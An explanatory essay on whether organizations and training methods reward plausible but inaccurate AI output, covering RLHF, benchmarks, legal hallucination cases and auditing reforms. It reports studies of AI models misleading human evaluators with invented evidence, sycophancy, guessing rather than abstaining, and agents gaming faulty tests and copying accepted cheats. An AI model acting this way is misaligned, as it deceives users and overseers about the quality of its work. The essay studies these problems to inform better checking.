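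AI output probably goes unchecked more often when managers buy a system mainly to announce it, because there is little reason to pay for checking the output if nobody relies on it. Managers who have promised investors that the company will use AI may also set targets for employees to use it. Pressure from investors could then lead to workslop, but these studies don't examine whether that pressure reaches employees.

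Researchers could test whether investors care about accuracy by adapting Westphal and Zajac's comparison of plans with and without an explanation. They could compare share price reactions to announcements of similar AI systems, some giving a tested error rate and others only a confident description. If investors reacted equally well to both, the stock market would give companies no extra reason to test their AI before announcing it.

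## Do organizations' rewards shape how AI models are trained and chosen?

An organization that accepts unchecked AI work lowers the quality of its own documents. It would affect the models only if its preferences reached their developers. That could happen when employees rate a model's answers and developers train on the ratings, when graders compare finished documents and publish a ranking, or when a company buys one model instead of another. Developers also try to score well on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models.

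Developers have documented that ratings affect training, and researchers that most popular benchmarks reward guessing. The idea that workplaces prefer plausible output strongly enough to affect ratings or benchmarks is still a conjecture, and there is very little public evidence on purchases.

### How ratings enter training

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, and developers then refine it. Refinement begins with training on ideal responses, according to an OpenAI description quoted by Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI. In a later step, people compare two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices and gives each answer a score. Developers then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often without drifting too far from its earlier behavior.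 This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The reward model can learn to score accurate answers higher only to the extent that raters recognize accuracy. If a rater doesn't know that a source is invented, they may prefer the answer that cites it because it looks better supported, and training will then make such answers more common.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when this kind of training increases sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistakes. In the paper's idealized version, training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly training favors answers with higher rewards. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

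Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement one point higher than correction. Training with β = 1 raises the odds of agreement from 0.25 to 0.25 × 2.72 = 0.68, so the model agrees about 40% of the time. With β = 2, it agrees about 65% of the time. If correction scored one point higher instead, training with β = 1 would reduce agreement to about 8%.

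Shapira and colleagues then checked how often real reward models favor agreement. They used factual prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The responses that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When they used the reward model to pick the highest-scoring of several responses, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

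These reward models favored the truth more often than not, which is evidence that preference training doesn't always favor pleasing answers. But a bias on a third of such prompts is large, and the questions had known answers.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question rates the answer, because that person may hold the mistaken belief. If they are right, when a manager asks for a report to support a plan, that manager's rating of the report is poor training data.

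### Training that made errors harder to spot

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes people worse at judging a model's answers. They hired 35 people to judge answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge computer programs, with ten minutes per program. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after the training.

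Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the questions, one based on people's judgments of similar answers and one on general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how the students checked code. The table shows the share of all judgments that were wrong and the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved.

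| Task | Wrong judgments, before and after training | Wrong answers approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, evaluators approved 6–14 percentage points more of the model's answers, although it had become hardly any more correct. In one case, their error rate ended up above 50%, which is worse than chance. When answering questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its wrong programs were harder to read but often passed every test the students wrote.

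Wen and colleagues paid the evaluators more for correct judgments, which gave them a reason to look for errors. The evaluators also spent at least as long on the trained model's answers as on the original model's. So they wanted accuracy but failed to notice when it was missing, unlike a manager who approves a report despite knowing it is doubtful. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on whether their answers were actually correct, the models misled people far less often.

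These models were small and are now very old, so the error rates shouldn't be taken as estimates for current models. But the experiment still clearly shows that people can approve more of a model's work without the work getting any better.

### An update that users liked at first

The best-documented example of how ratings can affect a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

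OpenAI confirmed in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it uses ChatGPT users' ratings to help teach its models, and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's later explanation that the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal.

Users' approval also persuaded OpenAI to release the model. Some testers had found it slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, but it did well in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users.

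Users then complained, so the behavior that had earned good ratings hurt the company's reputation. A user may enjoy flattery when rating one answer but tire of it or stop trusting it when it comes every day. Invented references might not produce the same backlash because, unlike excessive praise, they are hard to notice without looking them up.

The episode shows that approval can affect both how developers train a model and whether they release it. But it mainly concerned ChatGPT's manner, and it doesn't establish that ratings from people at work made the model worse.

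### Why guessing pays

Benchmarks can favor plausible errors even if no rater finds them persuasive. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models learn to guess because most tests reward guessing.

Kalai and colleagues begin their explanation with the first stage of training. A model can learn grammar from many examples because grammar follows patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. They prove that, in a simplified setting, a model fresh from this stage should have an error rate on such facts at least about as high as the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training data contains no errors.

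Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know". But suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that has a chance p of being right scores p on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so it should guess whenever p is above 0. If a wrong answer instead costs k points, guessing scores p − k(1 − p) on average. This is above 0 only when

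p > k/(1 + k)

With k = 3, the threshold is 3/4, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. At exactly 75%, three right answers earn 3 points and one wrong answer loses them all. (The 2025 paper pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but that is a slip, since its own formula gives 3.)

A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on 4,326 factual questions. The last three rows of this table show scores per 100 questions under different penalties.

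| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong answers | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| No answer | 2.6% | 63.2% |
| Score if errors cost nothing | 20.6 | 16.0 |
| Score if errors cost 1 point | −56.2 | −4.8 |
| Score if errors cost 3 points | −209.8 | −46.4 |

Benchmarks often use "accuracy" to mean the share of questions a model answers correctly. By that measure, o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini, although most of o4-mini's answers are wrong. When both models were instructed to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% of questions correctly and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower score was not due to less knowledge.

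Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores responses to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a response that doesn't help much gets 3 or 4, and a fair response that may contain factual errors gets 5 or 6. A false but helpful-looking response can therefore score higher than an honest refusal.

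They also had four leading models of the time answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers were inconsistent. This reduced errors, but also the share of right answers, which for Gemini 3 Pro fell from 71% to 61%. With a penalty of 1 point per error, however, its score per 100 questions rose from 43 to 52. A developer who wanted the highest share of right answers, the usual measure, would therefore reject a method that one who penalized errors would adopt. Without this method, and with a penalty of 3 points per error, all four models scored below the zero they would have received for never answering, even when the question stated the scoring rule.

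Kalai and colleagues say in a 2025 paper that developers use benchmark scores throughout development, from selecting data to choosing which model to deploy. Three of the four worked at OpenAI at the time, so they were in a good position to know. But they don't measure how much of models' guessing comes from benchmarks. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini even though the newer model gave fewer right answers in this test, so benchmark scores of this kind don't decide everything.

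Even if benchmarks cause models to guess, that would be weak evidence that organizations want plausible output. Tests that mark answers right or wrong are easy to run, and schools have long used them. A scoring rule could make errors common without anyone wanting them, as in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation of laboratories.

### Tests that penalize wrong answers

Some prominent benchmarks now do what Kalai and colleagues recommend. In October 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1 of a test of factual knowledge in fields such as business, law and health. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so k is 1. Refusing to answer leaves the score unchanged, and guessing raises it on average only when the guess is more than 50% likely to be right.

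Gemini 4 Carbon leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that leading models scored only slightly above 0 when the test began in November 2025. The new version removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so models have improved by more than the difference between the old and new scores.

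The ranking depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.1 gives the most right answers, 68%, and its score implies that about 22% of its answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply about 59% right and 5% wrong. If each error subtracted 3 points instead of 1, the same answers would give Gemini 4 Carbon about 45 points and Claude Fable 5.1 only about 2. This assumes the models would not answer more cautiously if told of the higher penalty. A hospital that wants very few false statements and a team looking for ideas to check later could reasonably choose different models.

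Penalties also affected the rankings in an older version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. GPT-5.5 gave the most correct answers (57%) but came third with a score of 20, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 33.

Kalai and colleagues complained that hallucination tests rarely reach the main leaderboards, but that is now less true. Artificial Analysis added one to its overall ranking of models when it moved the ranking toward business tasks, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. This gave developers a reason to reduce wrong answers even if they cared only about their overall position.

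Artificial Analysis also runs a stricter test for legal work, a version of a benchmark by Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms. It has 120 tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. A panel of three judges grades each document against a list of criteria, and the test also checks the document against its sources. Even a document that meets every criterion gets no credit if this check finds a material hallucination.

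Other benchmarks of office work still depend on judges' preferences. GDPval-AA covers tasks from 44 occupations and ranks models through blind comparisons of their work. Hiding the models' names keeps judges from favoring a famous brand, but they can still favor a polished document. In the Boston Consulting Group experiment, graders gave the highest ratings to the group with the fewest correct recommendations. This suggests that GDPval-AA's judges could make the same mistake, though accurate work may still win most comparisons, especially if the judges examine the files.

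### What business buyers want

Business buyers have good reasons to require accuracy. A law firm can't use a brief with invented cases, and a bank loses money if a model misreads its contracts. Developers know this and report their models' errors in their own publications. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, which Kalai and colleagues cite as a recent example, includes the score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. OpenAI has published research on why its own models hallucinate, and its *Why language models hallucinate*, written for a general audience, says that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can abstain.

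Harvey helped build the legal benchmark, which gives no credit to polished work with a material error. This is indirect evidence that its customers care about such errors, because a supplier would otherwise have little reason to help.

Companies may say they require accuracy and still choose a model because it is cheap, works with their existing software or performs well in a demonstration. A buyer who watches a model quickly produce an impressive report probably won't spend days checking its sources. There is no good public evidence on whether companies that find more errors in a model's work are less likely to renew their contracts. The claims that companies' purchases select for plausible output and that they strongly favor accuracy are therefore both conjectures.

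Developers also compete on style. Artificial Analysis's benchmark rates 30 personality traits and measures how models communicate, regardless of whether they are correct. This is reasonable to measure, since readers benefit from clear writing. It could do harm if developers improved a model's style by making it less accurate, but a model can improve in both.

### Answers that a computer can check

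Much current training doesn't rely on human approval. Developers give a model a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that has to pass a set of tests, and a computer scores the result. A persuasive explanation doesn't help if the program fails. Shapira and colleagues attribute any bias toward wrong answers in such training to a badly designed check, because a correct check would tell good results from bad ones. Wen and colleagues found that models misled people far less after being trained on whether their answers were actually correct, which also supports this approach.

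Automatic checking has two weaknesses. Kalai and colleagues' argument implies that a check that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else still rewards guessing. A check also covers only what its designer thought to test, so a program can pass without doing what the user wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. For reports and memos, a computer can confirm that a cited paper exists much more easily than it can judge whether the paper supports the argument, so training on such checks might fix invented references but leave misused ones.

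### Agents that copy accepted cheating

Once a check has accepted bad work, others may imitate it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models. The experiments used 20,111 AI agents, each a separate session of a model that could read files, write code and submit its work. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

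Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected the wrong result, so every correct program failed that test. The agent was instructed not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote such code to pass the faulty test, for example by making the program return the expected wrong answer for that one input. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

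In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, where each piece was labeled accepted or rejected based on whether it had passed the visible tests. Vaid then changed what agents saw. The rows below come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record | 6% (4 of 68) |
| Only a sentence saying that code that passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% (30 of 68) |
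| A teammate's cheat, labeled accepted | 96% |
| The same cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% (59 of 172) |

The second row is the most direct evidence on whether acceptance alone encourages bad work. These agents had no example to copy, yet one sentence about how the system accepted code made cheating about seven times as common, even though the instructions still forbade it. Some agents that did copy an accepted cheat gave its acceptance as their reason, writing that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable".

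However, cheating also spread when no code was labeled as accepted. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbors, and planted one agent that always cheated in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task. Agents may copy a cheat because it works, even if nobody has approved it.

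Cheating can therefore spread without being accepted, but acceptance makes it spread more. Acceptance also makes cheating harder to stop. When an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one recorded as accepted. A company that uses teams of agents would do better to check their work before accepting it than to correct the record later.

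The comparison with human organizations has limits. An employee who copies an accepted shortcut may want a promotion or fear looking slow, but these agents had no pay or career to protect. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The cheating also spread through the shared record without changing the models themselves. It might have lasting effects if developers trained a new model on the accepted work, but Vaid leaves that question open.

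The choice of model made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in training may partly explain this, but also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. To avoid agents that copy each other's shortcuts, a company would need to test models on its own kind of work before buying.

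## What makes accuracy pay, and does cheaper checking change the answer?

A retailer that orders too much stock because of a wrong forecast ends up with unsold goods, and its manager will want a better forecast next time, however professional the last one looked. This is the simplest argument against the idea that organizations prefer plausible output. Even an organization that never acts on its own reports may lose customers, its reputation or a lawsuit if those reports are false.

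### Buyers who need the truth

Catalini and colleagues point out that the first AI products to sell widely produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which users can judge in seconds. They attribute the sales to this ease of checking. If that is right, buyers preferred tools whose mistakes they could see, which suggests they cared about mistakes. But early models were also better at short tasks than at long ones, so buyers may simply have chosen the products that worked best.

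Competition should reinforce this preference. If two banks lend to similar customers and one relies on invented figures, that bank will make more bad loans and have to improve or shrink. This can happen even if no manager values truth, just as carelessness spread in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation without any researcher choosing it. But the errors must affect profits enough to stand out from other influences, which is more likely for loans than for strategy reports.

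Reputation may work more slowly. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, treats legitimacy as a stock that courts, journals and licensing bodies share. They replenish it when their output matches reality and deplete it when they issue AI-assisted judgments that nobody has verified. An institution that uses up its legitimacy may stay busy while the people it serves stop relying on it. On this view, legitimacy depends on accuracy in the long run, though the essay offers no measurements and doesn't say how long that is.

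But suppliers compete on accuracy only if their customers want it, and some customers want a favorable answer. In one Indian industry, competition and reputation both made reports less accurate until researchers changed who chose and paid their writers.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required industrial plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, whose report goes to both the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The rules look strict. Audit teams must have specified qualifications and be recertified every two years, no firm may audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor can lose its certificate for a false report.

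Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit (roughly $480), although measuring the pollution properly would have cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. An auditor who agreed on the results beforehand could skip the measurements and charge less, and a reputation for leniency attracted more clients. The regulator considered the reports useless and barely reviewed them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator. They took 473 plants around two cities and changed the system for a randomly chosen half of them for two years:

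- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within two weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

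The colleges also repeated readings at some of the other plants late in the second year, so Duflo and colleagues could compare auditors' reports with actual pollution under both systems. In the table, "just below the limit" means 75% to 100% of it.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Changed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
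| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants with the new system, mainly because the dirtiest plants had improved. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for those plants, and had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of all the plants in the year before the experiment. Under the old system, the regulator had little reason to use the audits because they were false, and this lack of use left auditors with little reason to make them accurate. More accurate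 reports gave plants a reason to expect that the regulator would act.

This is the clearest evidence available that accuracy depends on who chooses and pays the checker. The experiment assigned plants to the new system at random, and the colleges independently measured the true values. Some audit firms (nine in the first year and 15 in the second) worked under both systems at once, and these same firms reported more truthfully under the new one, so more honest or skilled auditors can't explain the difference.

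However, Duflo and colleagues made all the changes together, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without the repeat readings, a plant could pay its assigned auditor on the side. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. At the old price, auditors couldn't afford to take the readings. The study shows only that the combined changes in how auditors were chosen, paid and checked made them more accurate in one industry in one state.

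Research on credit ratings, which Duflo and colleagues cite, supports the same conclusion. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly stood to lose more business from them.

A startup that needs a SOC 2 report still chooses and pays its own examiner. The office equivalent of the Gujarat reform would be to have someone other than the report's author choose the fact-checker, and a third person repeat some of the checks.

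### Courts and invented citations

Lawyers who cite invented cases are more likely to be caught than most writers, because an opponent has a reason to look the cases up, and a judge can punish a lawyer who is caught. The fullest record is Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions that found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material. It also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

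| Date of count | Decisions listed | Average added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| June 9, 2025 | 149 | |
| December 16, 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The first two counts come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), and the latest comes from Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. Vaquill also analyzed the 1,492 American entries, of which 885 involve people representing themselves and 587 involve lawyers. Of the entries involving lawyers, 116 record a professional sanction and 158 record a payment. The median payment is $3,000 and the largest is $110,204, but these figures mix fines with opponents' legal fees.

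Some courts restrict lawyers' work as well as penalizing them financially. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a California attorney from representing the plaintiffs in an insurance dispute and ordered the attorney to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that the state's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT generated fictitious police testimony.

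Suppose checking the citations in a brief takes $600 of a lawyer's time. If the only risk were a $3,000 fine, checking would save money only if more than 20% of unchecked briefs led to a fine. If the risk were a suspension that lost the lawyer $100,000 in work, checking would save money if more than 0.6% of unchecked briefs led to a suspension. The threat of suspension is therefore probably a stronger deterrent than the typical fine.

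These penalties have not stopped the cases. Willison (2025) hoped in 2023 that publicity about the first famous case would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake, and now calls that hope naive. Vaquill counts four American entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by mid-October 2026.

The rise doesn't show that penalties fail, because lawyers may be using AI far more, or courts may be catching more errors. eDiscovery Today doubts that detection explains much, since better detection should also have revealed more cases from 2023 and 2024. But better detection might not reveal many older cases, because few people reread briefs after a lawsuit ends, and a case enters the database only when a court discusses it. Besides, most of the Americans in the database represented themselves, so they have no license to lose and may never have heard of the earlier penalties.

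The database grew no faster between May and October 2026 than in the five months before. If AI use in litigation kept growing, errors per AI-assisted brief may have fallen, because lawyers check more or because models invent less. Or Charlotin may be unable to add cases any faster. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Lee (2026), lists 100 suspected and confirmed cases. Neither list shows how common such errors are, which would require checking the citations in a random sample of all briefs.

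### Rules, contracts and insurance

American lawyers were already responsible for what they sign, but newer rules are more explicit. In 2024 the American Bar Association advised law firm managers to set clear policies on generative AI, and said that the amount of checking needed depends on the tool and the task. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a court rule change that requires filers to verify that the authorities they identify "exist and are accurately cited". However, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered requiring lawyers to certify their AI use and decided against it.

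A contract can also make accuracy a condition of payment, as the Australian government's contract did for the last instalment of Deloitte's fee. This works only if the client checks what it receives. *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents* (Robles, 2026) reports that an appeals board found possible AI forgery in a federal contractor's financial records. The parties were already in a dispute, so there was a reason to examine the records closely.

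Insurance can weaken or strengthen the incentive to check. Suppose an unchecked report has an expected loss of $32,000 and a check costs $20,000. An insurer that covers the whole loss whether or not the firm checks removes the firm's financial reason to do so. An insurer that excludes AI errors leaves the loss with the firm, which gains by checking if it has enough assets to cover the loss. The insurer could also cover AI errors but require checks, or charge firms that don't check at least $20,000 more.

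Catalini and colleagues expect AI suppliers to compete increasingly on how much of this risk they can take on. A supplier would sell a report along with a promise to pay if the report is wrong, which it could afford only if it checked cheaply and well. Such a promise is worth less for a strategy report because losses from bad advice are hard to trace.

### When a check costs almost nothing

Invented sources are the cheapest errors to find. Charlotin's automated reference checker processes three documents a month for free, according to TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). To apply the checking inequality, suppose one unchecked report in five cites an invented source, and exposure would cost the organization $300,000. A $20 check then pays for itself if an outsider has more than a 1 in 3,000 chance of exposing the error. Outsiders can use the same tools, so cheaper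 checking also makes exposure more likely.

As checking gets cheaper, invented sources will become better evidence of what organizations want. An organization that cares about accuracy might still skip a $20,000 check because it costs too much, but one that keeps skipping a $20 check either doesn't know the check exists or sees little harm in being wrong.

For some work, checking can go much further than looking up sources. A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so simple that a small program, a proof checker, can test each one. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that it doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates while writing such a proof, because the checker rejects anything invalid and the model has to try again.

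Writing computer-checked proofs about software used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, but nobody has to read them all. The original 1995 proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify.

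Proof checkers also avoid the problem Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat, where companies could pick lenient auditors. A sound proof checker gives the same result for a given proof no matter who runs it or pays for it.

Somebody still has to decide what to prove. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Claude's proofs cover 239 test programs, inputs smaller than 64 megabytes and a model of one kind of computer system. Within those limits, the programs won't crash or misuse memory, but they could still calculate a customer's bill incorrectly.

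### Claims with no quick test

Much of what organizations pay consultants and analysts for is harder to check than a citation or a program.

| Claim | How to check it | When the answer is available |
|---|---|---|
| The cited case exists | Search a court database | In seconds |
| The case supports the argument | Read it | In minutes or hours |
| Sales will rise by 5% next year | Wait for the figures | In a year |
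| The company should enter a new market | Compare the results of entering and staying out | Never, since it can do only one |
| The safeguards are adequate | Agree on a standard and examine them | Possibly never, if people dispute the standard |

Forecasts are the easiest of these to score, but one result isn't enough to judge a forecaster. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 140 yes-or-no questions to distinguish a forecaster who is right 70% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time. A company that commissions one sales forecast a year will never have that many. Judgments of adequacy can't be scored this way. In the teen pregnancy case, anyone could quickly find out that articles were missing, but a judge had to decide whether the government's reasons were good enough.

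Catalini and colleagues express the cost of checking as *w* × *t* / *S*, where *w* is the checker's pay, *t* is the time until the truth would come out by itself, and *S* is the checker's experience. The time matters because whoever approves the work remains responsible for it until the truth comes out. Experience helps experts see problems early, but they may charge so much that checking becomes more expensive. For example, if an expert has twice the experience but charges three times as much, the check costs 50% more.

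On this account, cheaper AI doesn't make strategy much cheaper to check, because *t* may be several years. Catalini and colleagues describe such work as "dangerously easy to fake", since an AI can produce persuasive arguments and good short-term figures long before anyone learns whether the plan was sound. They also expect a shortage of people who can judge it, because junior employees learn to recognize mistakes by doing routine work, which companies increasingly give to AI. They cite research that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI.

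The paper is theoretical, and it may underestimate how useful AI is as a checker. A model can look for contradictions in a strategy report, test its assumptions against past cases, or argue for the opposite conclusion. These checks could expose many bad strategies, though they can't establish that a strategy is right. Catalini and colleagues expect such checks to create false confidence, because different models make many of the same errors. Proofs largely avoid this problem, since a proof checker isn't a language model.

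### Checking as a ceremony

Cheap checks could become another procedure that organizations follow for appearance. A firm might run every report through an AI checker and attach the certificate without anyone reading the warnings. It could also choose a checker that rarely gives warnings, much as the plants in Gujarat chose lenient auditors. Certified auditors had been filing reports there for more than a decade before the experiment.

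Lawyers already place some trust in tools because of who sells them. In Charlotin's database, 117 of the American entries involving lawyers name an AI tool, and Vaquill counts roughly 30 to 40 of those as products sold to lawyers. In one of these cases, a federal appeals court warned that the risk remains even when "trusted legal technology providers" back a tool. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17–33% in legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering. Newer versions may do better, but a lawyer can't tell from the brand whether they do.

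Lovén distinguishes work that somebody has reproduced or tried to refute from work somebody has only "reviewed", and suggests credentials that would make professionals strictly liable for AI output they sign. Such liability would discourage careless signatures, but it might make professionals refuse to sign anything uncertain, including useful forecasts.

An organization can test its checks by planting errors. If it adds 20 false references to its reports before review and the reviewers find 19, the review works. If they find only five, the review is mostly a formality, even if they fill in the forms carefully. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman that proposes a similar test, in which an employer secretly changes what an inspector should find and sees whether the inspector reports it. An organization that wants only the certificate has no reason to run such a test, so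 a client, insurer or regulator would have to demand it.

### Errors that are harder to see

More accurate models will probably invent fewer sources, which is good for readers but makes it harder to notice a weak argument, since the sources it cites will be real. When a report cites a book that doesn't exist, critics can tell at once that nobody checked the reference, and they have a reason to examine the rest of the report.

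Lawyers have removed visible errors from court filings while leaving the false claims in place. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute over legal fees in which the defendants found fabricated quotations in the plaintiffs' brief. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI without verifying the citations and filed a correction the next day that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. In a similar case in Oregon, a lawyer deleted invented cases but kept the statements of law they had supported, and the court called this a coverup.

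A model that invents fewer sources has probably improved in other ways too, so it should also produce fewer weak arguments. But the risk of scandal, which gives organizations a reason to check, could fall faster than the number of errors. Suppose 20% of reports contain a serious error and outsiders expose 5% of those, so one report in 100 causes a scandal. If better models halve the share of reports with serious errors, but the remaining errors are so subtle that outsiders expose only 1% of them, scandals fall by 90%, to one report in 1,000.

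In Delaware, the defendants' lawyers read the corrected brief and told the court that it still contained the false descriptions. Their clients were paying them to find mistakes in it. Few strategy reports have a reader who is paid to do that.
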